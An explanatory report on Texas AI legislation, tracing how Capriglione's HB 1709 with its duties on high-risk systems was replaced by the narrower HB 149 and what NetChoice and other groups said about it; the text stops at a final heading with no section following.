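# NetChoice and the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, from HB 1709 to HB 149

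## What did the original Texas AI bill, HB 1709, require?

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) is the title of two successive bills in the Texas Legislature. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed the first, HB 1709, on 23 December 2024. It would have made companies guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, and it would have banned some uses of AI. Capriglione replaced it in March 2025 with a narrower bill, HB 149, which became law. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, took part in the debate over the legislation.

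NetChoice says in *About Us* that it works "to make the Internet safe for free enterprise and free expression". It represents Google, Meta and other large technology firms, according to The New York Times' *The Tech Lobbying Group Helping to Broaden the First Amendment’s Reach*. Much of its work is testimony. Its president, Steve DelBianco, has appeared at 25 congressional hearings and many more state sessions, according to a biography in the archive of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names. NetChoice also sues states over laws it considers unconstitutional. It and another trade group had already sued Texas over HB 20, a law on content moderation (a platform's choices about which user posts to remove, label, rank or recommend).

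### Where the bill came from

Capriglione, who represents part of Tarrant County, worked on data privacy before AI. He wrote the state's consumer privacy law and co-chaired its AI advisory council, according to Covington's *Texas Legislature to Consider Sweeping AI Legislation in 2025* (2024). In January 2024, the legislature's Innovation and Technology Caucus, which he chaired, issued a request for information. Government Technology's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft* traced several of the bill's features to the replies, including its restriction to high-risk systems. Capriglione said that more than 300 industry experts and others contributed, according to Pluribus News' *Texas lawmaker unveils sweeping AI bill for 2025*. He sent stakeholders a 41-page draft on 28 October 2024, asked for comments by 18 November, and filed a revised text five weeks after that deadline.

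Capriglione also sat on the steering committee of the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, a bipartisan body of more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a Washington think tank, convened the group, partly to avoid what the industry calls a "patchwork" of differing state AI laws. Senator Robert Rodriguez, a Democrat who sponsored Colorado's AI Act of 2024, was also on the committee. MultiState's *Texas Proposal Targets AI Developers, Deployers, and Distributors* described the Texas draft as a likely preview of model legislation from the group. The forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, wrote in February 2025 that the forum had played no role in the Texas bill, and that Capriglione had worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group.

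The wording of HB 1709 shows that it borrowed from Colorado's AI law. Its basic duty on developers repeats, almost word for word, a sentence in the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). Both texts also exempt nearly the same list of everyday software, including calculators and spell-checkers. Capriglione added duties for distributors, a list of banned uses, a testing programme and a state AI council. Covington named the European Union's AI Act as Capriglione's other model. Colorado has since replaced its law with a narrower one, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

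### Which systems the bill covered

Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, the filed text of HB 1709, applied most of its duties to "high-risk" AI systems. Section 551.001 defined these as AI systems that are a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. A factor was substantial only if the decision-maker considered it, it was likely to alter the outcome, and it weighed more heavily than any other factor. Colorado's test was looser, requiring only that an AI output assist in the decision and be capable of changing it. The October draft, Capriglione's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, had also used a looser test, which required only a "contributing factor".

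Suppose a bank gives an AI-generated credit score 40 per cent of the weight in a loan decision and a loan officer's judgement 60 per cent. Colorado's test would cover the system because the score could change the result, but HB 1709's would not, because the officer's judgement counted for more. Meyer (2025) reported in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* that Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who largely supported the bill, objected that companies could escape it by having a human rubber-stamp the system's recommendations. The attorney general could have argued that a recommendation nobody examines is the factor that weighs most, but he would have had to prove how a particular company reached its decisions, which is hard to do from outside.

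HB 1709 defined a consequential decision as one with a material, legal or similarly significant effect on a consumer's access to, or the cost or terms of, anything in thirteen listed areas. These were criminal justice decisions such as sentencing and parole, education, employment, financial services, essential government services, household utilities, health care, housing, insurance, legal services, transport, elections, and an unexplained category of "constitutionally protected services or products". Colorado's list had eight areas.

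The Texas list included employment, but the same section defined a consumer as a Texas resident acting "only in an individual or household context" and excluded anyone acting in an employment context. It is therefore unclear whether a job applicant screened out by an algorithm was a "consumer." The October draft avoided this problem because its definition covered every Texas resident.

HB 1709 defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful discrimination against a protected group that an AI system creates once a company deploys it. Colorado's act and the October draft both used the phrase "unlawful differential treatment or impact". The filed bill dropped that phrase and covered only discrimination that state or federal law already forbids. It did not require intent. Where existing law prohibits disparate impact, as federal employment law can, a company would still have been liable for a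 worse outcome for a protected group even if no one intended it.

### What companies had to do

HB 1709 would have required developers, distributors, and deployers of AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Developers build the systems, distributors put them on the market, and deployers use them. Each group would also have had its own further duties.

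Under section 551.003, a developer had to give every deployer a written "High-Risk Report" before handing over a high-risk system. The report covered:

- how deployers should and should not use the system
- its known limitations and risks of discrimination
- its measured accuracy, explainability, transparency, reliability and security
- a summary of the type of training data, and the checks the developer had made on that data for bias
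- suitable principles, processes and staff for the deployer's own risk policy

After a substantial modification, the developer had 30 days to supply updated information. A developer with reason to believe its system broke the rules had to fix it immediately, if necessary by withdrawing, disabling or recalling it. Developers also had to keep detailed records of the data they used to train generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content.

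One paragraph of section 551.003 went further than the rest. If a developer knew or should have known that a high-risk system posed a risk of discrimination, unlawful use of personal data or manipulation, it had to investigate immediately and inform the attorney general in writing. Read literally, this would have required companies to report themselves before any harm had occurred, since hardly any system that ranks loan or job applicants is free of such risks. The paragraph also required an account of "the nature of the non-compliance", which suggests that Capriglione intended a narrower duty, but the bill did not define one.

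Section 551.004 required distributors to pull a non-compliant system from the market and tell its developer. Colorado's act has no equivalent requirement. Under section 551.009, a distributor or deployer also took on all of a developer's obligations if it put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modified one, or repurposed an ordinary system for a high-risk use.

Deployers had to do most of the recurring paperwork. Section 551.005 required them to suspend a non-compliant system immediately. Section 551.006 required an impact assessment every year, and another within ninety days of any "intentional and substantial modification". Each assessment had to describe the system's purpose, inputs and outputs, performance, monitoring and cybersecurity, as well as its risks of discrimination and the steps taken against them. Deployers had to keep these records for at least three years after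 they last deployed the system. Section 551.008 required both deployers and developers to have a written risk management policy. Under section 551.011, a deployer that learned its system had caused discrimination had to notify the affected consumers and the authorities as soon as practicable.

According to Meyer, Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, argued that developers modify the most advanced language models almost monthly, so companies would constantly be rewriting these documents. The bill's definitions weaken that criticism somewhat, because a modification counted only if it was deliberate and reasonably increased the risk of algorithmic discrimination. Most updates to a language model don't obviously meet that definition, but a company would still have had to examine each one to find out.

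HB 1709 required companies to notify consumers before or during any interaction with a high-risk system meant to deal with them. Under Section 551.007, the notice had to tell consumers that they were dealing with AI, what decision the system might make about them, which factors it would use, and how its human and automated parts worked together. Companies had to give this notice even when the use of AI was obvious, a case that Colorado exempts.

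Section 551.010 applied specifically to businesses of the kind NetChoice represents. It required social media platforms and other digital services to make advertisers agree to terms that kept high-risk AI systems off the platform if they could expose users to discrimination or to one of the banned uses.

### Banned uses

Sections 551.051 to 551.056 prohibited some AI systems whether or not they were high-risk. No one could develop or deploy AI that:

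- uses subliminal or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm
- gives people a "social score" based on their behaviour or personal characteristics
- infers sensitive attributes, such as race or political opinions, from biometric data (with an exception for labelling lawfully acquired data)

The bill also barred using AI to identify specific people from biometric data and images gathered online, and using traits such as race, age or disability to distort a person's behaviour in harmful ways.

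The broadest ban was section 551.056, on child sexual abuse material and unlawful sexual deepfakes. It covered systems that produce such images and any system "capable of producing" them. A general-purpose image generator may well be capable of this despite its developer's filters, and the section made no allowance for safeguards. Critics warned that HB 1709 could outlaw models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and this provision gives that warning its strongest support. Scherer, too, thought it raised free-speech concerns.

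### Consumers' rights and penalties

Section 551.108 would have let consumers appeal a consequential decision by a high-risk system if it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and get a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision. It did not specify who would hear the appeal, set a deadline or require human review, which Colorado's act requires where technically feasible. The bill would also have changed the state privacy law to let people find out whether a company used their personal data in AI, and for what purpose.

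The attorney general was the main enforcer and could demand companies' risk policies and impact assessments under section 551.104 and seek court orders and fines under section 551.106. State agencies could also suspend the licences of people who broke the bans, or fine them up to $100,000. Between October and December, Capriglione relaxed several duties in his draft but sharply raised the fines.

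| Provision | October 2024 draft | HB 1709 as filed |
|---|---|---|
| Regular impact assessments | Twice a year | Once a year |
| Trained staff to oversee AI decisions | Required | No such duty |
| Emotion recognition without consent | Banned | No ban |
| Consumer lawsuits over banned uses | Allowed | No such right |
| Fine per uncured violation | $5,000–$10,000 | $50,000–$100,000 |
| Fine per banned use or incurable violation | $40,000–$100,000 | $80,000–$200,000 |
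| Daily fine for continued violation | $1,000–$20,000 | $2,000–$40,000 |

HB 1709 gave distributors duties, but its provisions on fines named only developers and deployers. The attorney general's clearest remedy against distributors was a court order.

### Relief for business

The largest concession was in section 551.002, which exempted all small businesses, as defined by the US Small Business Administration, from the whole chapter, including its bans. Colorado's act exempts only deployers with fewer than fifty employees, and only from some duties and under certain conditions. Section 551.101 of the Texas bill also exempted developers of open-source systems if they published the model's weights (the numerical values it learned in training) and took reasonable steps to prevent high-risk use.

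The bill also gave larger companies some protection. The attorney general had to give 30 days' notice before suing, and a company that fixed the problem in that time and documented the fix avoided the lawsuit. A company that had carried out its listed duties was presumed to have used reasonable care. Companies could reuse impact assessments they had prepared under a similar law, and cities and counties could not add their own rules on high-risk AI.

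Chapter 552 created a regulatory sandbox, a state programme in which companies could test AI systems for up to 36 months with some rules suspended, in return for quarterly reports. Participants were exempt from the bill's own duties only during research, testing and other work before deployment, and were never exempt from its bans. But section 551.104 already barred the attorney general from seeking civil penalties over systems that had not left a pre-deployment environment, whether or not their makers had joined the sandbox. The main benefit would have been relief from other state regulations, but its value is hard to judge because the bill did not list which ones an agency could suspend.

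Chapter 553 proposed a ten-member Texas Artificial Intelligence Council, including eight voting members of the public appointed by the governor, lieutenant governor and speaker. The council would help business by identifying laws that impede AI development and recommending reforms. But it could also adopt standards for "ethical" AI development, which left companies unsure how much regulation might follow. It would also have a mandate to investigate whether technology companies used tools "designed to censor competitors or users", a subject close to that of NetChoice's existing lawsuit against Texas.

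## What did NetChoice say about the original bill?

NetChoice responded to the October 2024 draft with a short press statement that was friendly but objected to parts of the text. It does not appear to have published anything about HB 1709 itself, which Capriglione filed eight weeks later. It explained its reasoning more fully to lawmakers in Wisconsin and Virginia, who were considering AI regulation in the same months.

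### The October 2024 statement

NetChoice published its press statement, *Texas Lawmakers Should Consider Balanced AI Rules to Protect Texans and Innovation*, the week Capriglione released his draft. DelBianco said NetChoice was "excited by leaders like Rep. Capriglione's attention to the importance of AI" and thanked him for inviting comments. He looked forward to working with Capriglione on laws that would protect Texans from people who misuse AI, respect constitutional rights and help the state's technology business keep growing.

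NetChoice called the draft "a good start" but warned of "a few concerning provisions that would stifle AI development and deployment in Texas", without naming them. It may have meant some of the strict rules that Capriglione removed before December, but its warning was too general to link to any particular change.

Its main argument was that existing law already dealt with the harms. AI is a tool, NetChoice wrote, and anyone using a tool must already obey laws against discrimination, bias and abuse in fields such as health care, finance and education. It therefore wanted Texas to close specific loopholes, and suggested two changes:

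- make clear that AI-manipulated images exploiting minors are illegal under existing statutes
- extend the state's privacy law to identifiable deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) that someone shares with intent to harm

Both changes were aimed at people who abuse AI, while HB 1709's ban on systems capable of producing such images also put developers at risk. Despite its praise, NetChoice was proposing a different and much smaller bill, since neither change addressed hiring, lending or housing decisions, the main subject of the draft.

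DelBianco said that future laws should respect constitutional rights, but he did not argue that the draft violated them. The statement is easy to mistake for a response to HB 1709 because NetChoice wrote that Capriglione had "introduced" his framework when he had only circulated a draft.

### HB 1709 never had a recorded hearing

Trade associations usually put their detailed objections to a bill on the record at a committee hearing. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for HB 1709, announced on 10 February that the bill's first hearing would take place later that month, early in the session (*Legislative update*, 2025).

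The House did not refer the bill to a committee until 14 March, according to the Texas House of Representatives' *House Journal* (2025). It went to the Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency, which Capriglione chaired. He filed HB 149 the same day to replace HB 1709. BillTrack50's *TX HB1709* gives the referral as the bill's last action and lists it as dead on 2 June 2025. FastDemocracy's *HB 1709* is incomplete because it shows only the December filing.

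NetChoice had no opportunity to submit testimony against HB 1709. Capriglione instead put HB 149 on the agenda for the committee's 26 March meeting, as the Texas House of Representatives' *Notice of Public Hearing* (2025) shows, and NetChoice submitted testimony against that bill.

NetChoice could still have criticised HB 1709 in a letter or press release, but none has come to light, and no known NetChoice text calls the bill burdensome or unconstitutional. *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page listing NetChoice's work on the subject, includes the October statement and several items from the following months, on topics such as self-driving cars and President Trump's executive orders, but nothing on HB 1709 as filed. The list is incomplete, since it omits the testimony against HB 149, and NetChoice may have raised objections with Capriglione in private.

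NetChoice has used such language about other states' bills. It told Connecticut lawmakers that the core rules in SB 5 were "unconstitutional, redundant and economically harmful". It argued that standards such as "reasonably foreseeable" are too vague to satisfy the constitutional right to due process. HB 1709 used the same phrase in its basic duty to guard against discrimination, so NetChoice could have made this objection in Texas too. However, much of its case against SB 5 concerned rules on AI companions and age checks, which were not central to HB 1709, so its views on the Connecticut bill are weak evidence of what it would have said about the Texas one.

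### What NetChoice told other states

On 15 October 2024, thirteen days before the Texas draft appeared, NetChoice's general counsel, Bartlett Cleland (2024), set out the existing-law argument at length to a Wisconsin legislative committee studying AI regulation. He testified that hundreds of laws already govern AI. Health privacy law and Food and Drug Administration guidelines apply to medical AI, he said, and credit reporting and equal credit laws apply to AI in finance. He added that the Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act limit the use of AI in employment, credit and housing "to prevent disparate impacts".

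Cleland conceded that current law did not deal perfectly with "every conceivable AI harm". He wanted legislators to fill particular gaps and avoid "a redundant layer of AI law" that would slow innovation and add little protection.

Cleland discussed two gaps in the most detail, and NetChoice would raise both in Texas. He said that people who make sexual images of real children with AI were arguing in court that child pornography laws did not apply. He recommended a model bill that would extend the legal definition of child pornography to images in which someone has used AI to add a real child's recognisable features. A second model bill would ban distributing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, if the intent is to coerce, harass or intimidate. Both bills exempted satire and political commentary, and protected media clearly labelled as synthetic. Cleland praised Wisconsin for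 already acting on both problems. NetChoice's suggestions for Texas thus seem to have come from an existing national programme and to have owed little to the details of Capriglione's draft.

NetChoice took a harder line in Virginia, where the legislature passed HB 2094 in February 2025. The bill would have required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination in high-risk systems used for decisions about work, loans, housing, insurance and health care (Levi and Ridgway, 2025, *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions*). Czerniawski (2025), an analyst at the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, described the Virginia bill to Texas lawmakers as a "similar companion" to HB 1709.

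NetChoice urged Governor Glenn Youngkin to veto the Virginia bill, HB 2094. It argued that the bill copied a restrictive European model that had harmed technology and economic growth, and that a bipartisan task force in the US House of Representatives had recommended a more balanced approach. The criticism would fit HB 1709 too, since Capriglione had also drawn on the European Union's AI Act. But the Virginia bill had already passed, and a veto was the obvious way to stop it. In October, Capriglione had been asking for comments on a draft, so NetChoice had good reason to be polite.

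Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 on 24 March 2025. According to Czerniawski, he explained that "there are many laws currently in place that protect consumers". NetChoice had been making the same argument, although its letter may not have been what persuaded him. Consumer privacy groups had also opposed the bill in its existing form. In a letter that the privacy organisation EPIC (2025) published in February, they supported regulating AI in consequential decisions but warned that the bill was too weak to protect people.

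### The letter NetChoice did not sign

A coalition of more than 20 free-market groups criticized the October draft much more strongly than NetChoice did. In an open letter to Texas representatives, available from Texas Policy Research, the groups opposed the draft outright and warned of "restrictive regulations and burdensome compliance costs". The 24 signers included Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Czerniawski. No one signed for NetChoice, so the warning should not be attributed to it. The groups were writing about the draft, not HB 1709.

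The coalition agreed with NetChoice that Texas should rely on current laws. It also objected that the draft imitated Colorado's AI law. Colorado's governor had immediately expressed concerns about that law and called for a federal standard. The coalition predicted that the draft's costs and penalties would drive investment out of Texas, and recommended Utah's lighter rules as a model. NetChoice, by contrast, offered to help Capriglione improve his draft and did not ask him to abandon it.

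NetChoice would have found it awkward to endorse the coalition's argument that heavy regulation hurts small companies and so favours "Big Tech", which includes NetChoice members such as Google and Meta. That may be why NetChoice did not sign, or it may not have been asked, as nearly all the signatories came from think tanks and advocacy groups. The argument is weaker against HB 1709 than it sounds, because the filed bill exempted small businesses altogether.

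### Did existing law already cover AI?

NetChoice's argument is strongest on what HB 1709 would have prohibited. The filed bill covered only discrimination that was already illegal, so on this point it added duties to look for and prevent violations but created no new offence. Hodan Omaar made a similar criticism of the filed bill in Meyer's article, saying Texas would be adding "a third layer of regulation" to federal and state discrimination law. She works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives funding from Alphabet and Microsoft.

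The Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, responded in its *FAQ for Texas TRAIGA skeptics* (2025) that current discrimination laws focus on intentional acts and therefore miss algorithms that do unintended harm. This goes too far, because federal employment and housing law can both cover unintended disparate impact, as Cleland had pointed out in Wisconsin. The coalition's claim that AI "currently has no governance, no rules" is wrong for the same reason.

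A better reply is that people can't contest an AI decision they don't know about or can't examine. Suppose an employer's software favours career patterns more common among men, and rejects a qualified woman. She may have a good claim under the Civil Rights Act, but she receives only a standard rejection email, which gives her no reason to suspect discrimination. Even if she does suspect it, she can't see how the software ranked her or treated other women.

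The existing-law argument is more convincing for loans than for hiring. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, one of the laws Cleland cited, already entitles people to know why a lender turned them down, but employers generally don't have to give rejected job applicants a reason.

The notices that HB 1709 required would have filled part of the gap, but they might not have helped the woman in the example. The bill may not have counted job applicants as consumers, and a company could have avoided the duty to notify by giving a recruiter's judgement more weight than the software's. The yearly impact assessments would not have helped her directly, since companies would have had to show them to the attorney general on request but not to the people they had rejected.

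NetChoice did not dispute that disclosure is useful. Cleland told the Wisconsin committee that organisations "should commit to disclosing when AI is being used and for what purposes". He added that they might need to explain the key factors behind a decision where AI materially affects consumers. He proposed this as a voluntary commitment, but HB 1709 would have made it compulsory. Voluntary disclosure is least likely to work where people need it most, because a company that suspects its system discriminates has a strong reason not to say so.

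The existing-law argument also doesn't settle who should be responsible. NetChoice wrote that "anyone using any tool" must already obey the law, and discrimination law does apply mainly to the employer, lender or landlord who makes the decision, and much less to the company that built the software. HB 1709 would have given that company duties too. The Transparency Coalition considered this one of the bill's main benefits, arguing that large developers were pushing all the liability for AI errors onto the smaller businesses that use their systems. NetChoice's members include some of those developers, who had more to lose from this change than from a rule that only repeated existing law.

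## How did HB 1709 become HB 149?

Capriglione filed HB 149 on 14 March 2025, the last day for filing bills that session. He kept the title of HB 1709 and parts of its text but dropped nearly all its duties for private companies. HB 1709 would have required companies to look for discrimination by high-risk AI systems and prevent it. HB 149 instead forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully.

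### What the rewrite changed

The table compares Capriglione's *H.B. No. 1709* with the first version of its replacement, Capriglione's *H.B. No. 149*, and with the final law, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*.

| Provision | HB 1709 | HB 149 as filed | HB 149 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | High-risk systems | All AI systems | All AI systems |
| Discrimination | Duty to prevent it | Ban on intentional discrimination | Same ban, with relief for insurers and banks |
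| Impact assessments and risk policies | Required | None | None |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Companies with high-risk systems | Government agencies | Government agencies and health care providers |
| Social scoring | Banned for everyone | Banned for government | Banned for government |
| Child abuse images and unlawful sexual deepfakes | Ban on systems "capable of producing" them | Ban on systems made solely for that purpose | Same ban, plus sexual chatbots that imitate children |
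| Political viewpoint discrimination | No rule | Banned | Ban on systems made solely to violate constitutional rights |
| Consumer appeals | High-risk systems | All AI systems | None |
| Small businesses | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Open-source developers | Exempt under conditions | Covered | Covered |
| AI council | Can adopt rules | Cannot adopt rules | Cannot adopt binding rules |
| Sandbox | Up to 36 months | Up to 36 months | Up to 36 months |
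| Time to fix a violation | 30 days | 60 days | 60 days |

Most of HB 1709 depended on the high-risk category. When Capriglione removed it, he also removed the requirements that developers report to their customers, that companies have risk policies, and that social media platforms set AI terms for advertisers. The final law also lacks HB 1709's grants for training AI workers and the right it gave people to find out whether a company uses their personal data in AI.

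HB 149 limits several other rules to government. State and local bodies may not use AI to give people a social score if the score could lead to unjustified treatment or infringe their legal rights. This ban does not cover private parties such as landlords. The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI also falls mainly on government agencies, but health care providers must tell patients when they use AI in treatment. They must do so by the date treatment starts, except in an emergency.

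HB 149 also narrows the ban on using AI to identify specific people from biometric data and images gathered online, so that it covers only government use. The ban applies only where the person has not consented and gathering the data would infringe a legal right. Companies remain subject to an older Texas law that requires consent before they capture fingerprints or face scans for commercial purposes. HB 149 exempts AI training from that law unless someone uses the system to identify a specific person. HB 1709 contained a similar exemption, and HB 149 adds another for systems that prevent fraud or protect security.

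In some ways, HB 149 covers more than HB 1709 did. It drops the small-business exemption, so it applies to a two-person start-up as well as to Google, and it covers systems that play no part in decisions about loans or jobs. It also bans AI intended to encourage people to harm themselves, hurt others or commit crimes. The filed version barred political viewpoint discrimination, but lawmakers later replaced that rule with a narrower clause on constitutional rights. Losing the exemption adds little burden for most small businesses, because the final law does not require them to write assessments and mainly prohibits deliberate misconduct.

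The change to the ban on child abuse images matters more to large developers. Under HB 1709, it was enough that a system could make such images. Under HB 149, the state must show that the developer's "sole intent" was to produce or distribute illegal material. This protects ordinary image generators, but it could also protect a developer who expects illegal use of a system and can point to another purpose for it.

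HB 149 kept the council and sandbox but changed their powers. The council now has seven members and can advise the legislature, but it cannot adopt binding rules. The final law also dropped "investigate" from HB 1709's instruction that the council "investigate and evaluate" whether technology companies censor users or competitors. The sandbox lets companies test AI without a state licence or registration they would otherwise need, but they must still obey the law's bans.

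### From preventing harm to proving intent

HB 1709 imposed a duty of reasonable care, so a company that failed to check a risky system could break the law even if it meant no harm. Section 552.056 of the final law prohibits developing or deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class", such as people of a particular race, sex, age or religion. The section does not require companies to check their systems.

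Under the same section, disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate". The filed version had a similar provision. Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas* instead reported that "disparate treatment" alone would not prove intent. Lawyers use "disparate treatment" to mean intentional discrimination, so the misquoted clause would have meant that deliberate discrimination did not prove an intent to discriminate.

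The words "by itself" still allow the attorney general to use unequal results alongside other evidence in a case. The clause applies only "for purposes of this section", so it does not remove liability for unintended discrimination under federal employment or housing law.

The final law regulates insurance and banking less than HB 1709 would have. Its discrimination ban does not apply to insurance services if the insurer is already subject to insurance laws on unfair discrimination or similar practices. A federally insured bank counts as complying with the ban if it follows all state and federal banking laws.

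### One hiring tool under both bills

Suppose a large Texas employer buys software that scores job applications, and its recruiters reject everyone below a certain score without reading the applications. The software was trained on records of recent hires, most of them young. It scores 60 per cent of applicants over 50 below the cutoff, but only 40 per cent of younger applicants. Neither the employer nor the developer intended this difference.

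HB 1709 would have treated the software as high-risk because its score decided who was rejected. Before supplying the software, the developer would have had to report known and foreseeable risks of discrimination to the employer. The employer would have had to assess those risks every year. The bill did not specifically require a comparison of rejection rates by age, but a competent assessment would probably have included one and shown the gap.

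The gap would not automatically have violated HB 1709, which covered only discrimination that was already unlawful. The federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act can apply to unintended harm, but courts disagree about whether job applicants can bring such claims. An employer can also defend a practice that is based on a reasonable factor other than age. If the discrimination was unlawful, HB 1709 would have required the employer to notify the authorities and affected consumers, and to stop using the software until it complied. The bill's definition of "consumer" was unclear, however, and might have excluded job applicants.

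Under HB 149, neither company has to test the software or report the gap. To win, the attorney general would need evidence of intent, such as an email asking the developer to screen out people who graduated before 1995. Showing only that the software rejected older people more often would not be enough. Rejected applicants could still sue under existing employment law, but they would first have to discover the problem.

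The case is harder when an employer learns about the gap and keeps using the software because it saves money. HB 149 does not define intent, so it is unclear whether knowingly continuing would count as intent. HB 1709 would have handled this case better, since its duty of care applied to known risks.

HB 149 offers more protection than HB 1709 against deliberate discrimination in some cases. It covers small employers that HB 1709 would have exempted, and software that influences a decision less than a recruiter's judgement does. Its discrimination ban also protects members of a protected class whether or not they count as consumers. But this would not help the older applicants in the example, because nobody intended to reject them for their age.

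### How the bill became law

LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025) gives the dates and votes:

| Date | Action | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2025 | Capriglione files HB 149 | |
| 26 March | House committee hears testimony | |
| 2 April | House committee approves a substitute text | |
| 22 April | House gives preliminary approval | 137–10 |
| 23 April | House passes the bill | 146–3 |
| 1 May | Senate committee hears testimony | |
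| 23 May | Senate passes an amended version | 31–0 |
| 30 May | House accepts the Senate's changes | 121–17 |
| 22 June | Governor Greg Abbott signs the bill | |
| 1 January 2026 | The law takes effect | |

The April substitute narrowed the bill further. According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis, C.S.H.B. 149*, the substitute removed a ban on AI systems that intentionally use deceptive trade practices, added the exemption for insurers, and ruled out private lawsuits under the bill. The analysis does not list the consumer appeal right among the substitute's provisions, and the final law does not include it.

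Senator Charles Schwertner, the bill's Senate sponsor, added exceptions for hospital districts and universities on the day it passed. *Texas Senate approves TRAIGA, the landmark Texas Responsible AI Act* (2025) reported that the bill's requirements would not cover these institutions. The final text instead excludes them from the definition of "governmental entity", which frees them from the bans on social scoring and biometric identification by government, but not from the whole law.

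The bill would cost $25 million and add 20 full-time state employees, including 12 in the attorney general's office, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025). The final law excuses state agencies from new mandatory duties in any year the legislature does not specifically fund those duties. Abbott signed it while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and issued a statement about a possible conflict with federal law.

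### Penalties and defences

The attorney general must give a company written notice and 60 days to fix a violation before suing. If the company fixes it, documents the repair and makes any necessary changes to its policies, he cannot sue. Otherwise, a court can impose:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that the company could have fixed, or for breaking a written promise to the attorney general
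- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that cannot be fixed
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day a violation continues

The first range is much lower than the $50,000 to $100,000 in HB 1709, but the other two are the same. State agencies can also suspend a violator's licence or impose a penalty of up to $100,000. They can do so only after the licence holder has been found to have broken the law and the attorney general has recommended action.

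DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) listed the law's protections from liability ("safe harbors") among the features meant to make it friendlier to innovation. A company is not liable when someone else uses its AI system in a prohibited way. It also has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing, feedback from others or certain internal reviews.

The discovery defence became broader as the bill advanced. The filed version protected a company that "discovers and cures" a violation, but the final version dropped "and cures". Under a literal reading, a company could find a violation through testing, do nothing about it and still escape liability. A court might reject that reading because it would make the 60-day repair period largely pointless for companies that test their systems.

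The final law also gives the attorney general weaker investigative powers. HB 1709 would have let him demand documents whenever he had reasonable cause to suspect a violation. Under HB 149, he can demand them only after a consumer submits a complaint through his website, and the law gave him until 1 September 2026, eight months after it took effect, to set up the complaint system. HB 149 also dropped the impact assessments that HB 1709 would have required, so he cannot request those even after a complaint.

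### Why Capriglione rewrote the bill

Capriglione did not immediately respond when Pluribus News asked about the new bill in March. Spencer Ward, executive director of the legislature's Innovation and Technology Caucus, said the bill was "a better reflection of the stakeholder input" from various groups over the previous few months. Ward did not say which groups had persuaded Capriglione or what they had asked him to change.

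Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill* attributed the overhaul to criticism from business and free-market groups. MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025) said industry considered the original requirements too vague and broad. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Gov. Abbott Signs AI Measure to Prevent Potential Abuse* (2025) reported that Capriglione's fellow Republicans found the language based on Colorado's law too restrictive. Their view may have mattered most, since Republicans controlled the legislature and Capriglione needed their votes.

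The criticism did not make him abandon HB 1709 right away. In February, he told Pluribus News that algorithmic bias and censorship gave Texans "valid reasons" to demand accountability, and he promised to keep working with stakeholders. He seems either to have changed his mind about the bill's basic approach within a few weeks or to have kept defending it publicly while preparing a replacement.

The Trump administration's policy strengthened the free-market case during those months. On 23 January, President Trump replaced the Biden administration's AI order with one that promoted American AI dominance. Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation" at a summit in Paris on 11 February. CIO Dive presented the Texas rewrite as a sign that the federal approach was spreading to the states. The timing is consistent with that account, but it does not establish that Trump or Vance changed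 Capriglione's mind.

Governor Youngkin issued the Virginia veto ten days after Capriglione filed HB 149, so it cannot explain the rewrite, although Capriglione might have expected a veto. It could still have affected later changes to the bill. At the House hearing two days after the veto, Czerniawski cited it while urging the committee to reject HB 149 in its existing form.

### R Street's praise and call for a veto

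Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had signed the coalition letter against the October draft, told Pluribus News in March that the rewrite was "a sensible course correction" away from European-style regulation, but he said its content moderation rules raised "red flags". In an article that month, the R Street Institute said HB 149 had dropped the most heavy-handed parts of the original and argued that other states should learn from Texas and from the Virginia veto.

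Thierer was more critical once the bill had passed. He agreed that it had improved but said it "still represents excessive regulation of AI commerce and speech" and predicted a court challenge. In June, R Street and other free-market groups urged Abbott to veto the bill, according to Bloomberg Government. The Transparency Coalition praised it and asked him to sign it, according to Pluribus News.

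R Street's veto request is surprising because lawmakers had by then removed the viewpoint rule that Thierer criticised in March. One likely explanation is that in March he was comparing HB 149 with HB 1709, but by June the alternative was no Texas law. Thierer also said Congress was better placed to handle these issues, and the proposed federal moratorium made leaving them to Congress look more realistic.

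### NetChoice's part in the rewrite

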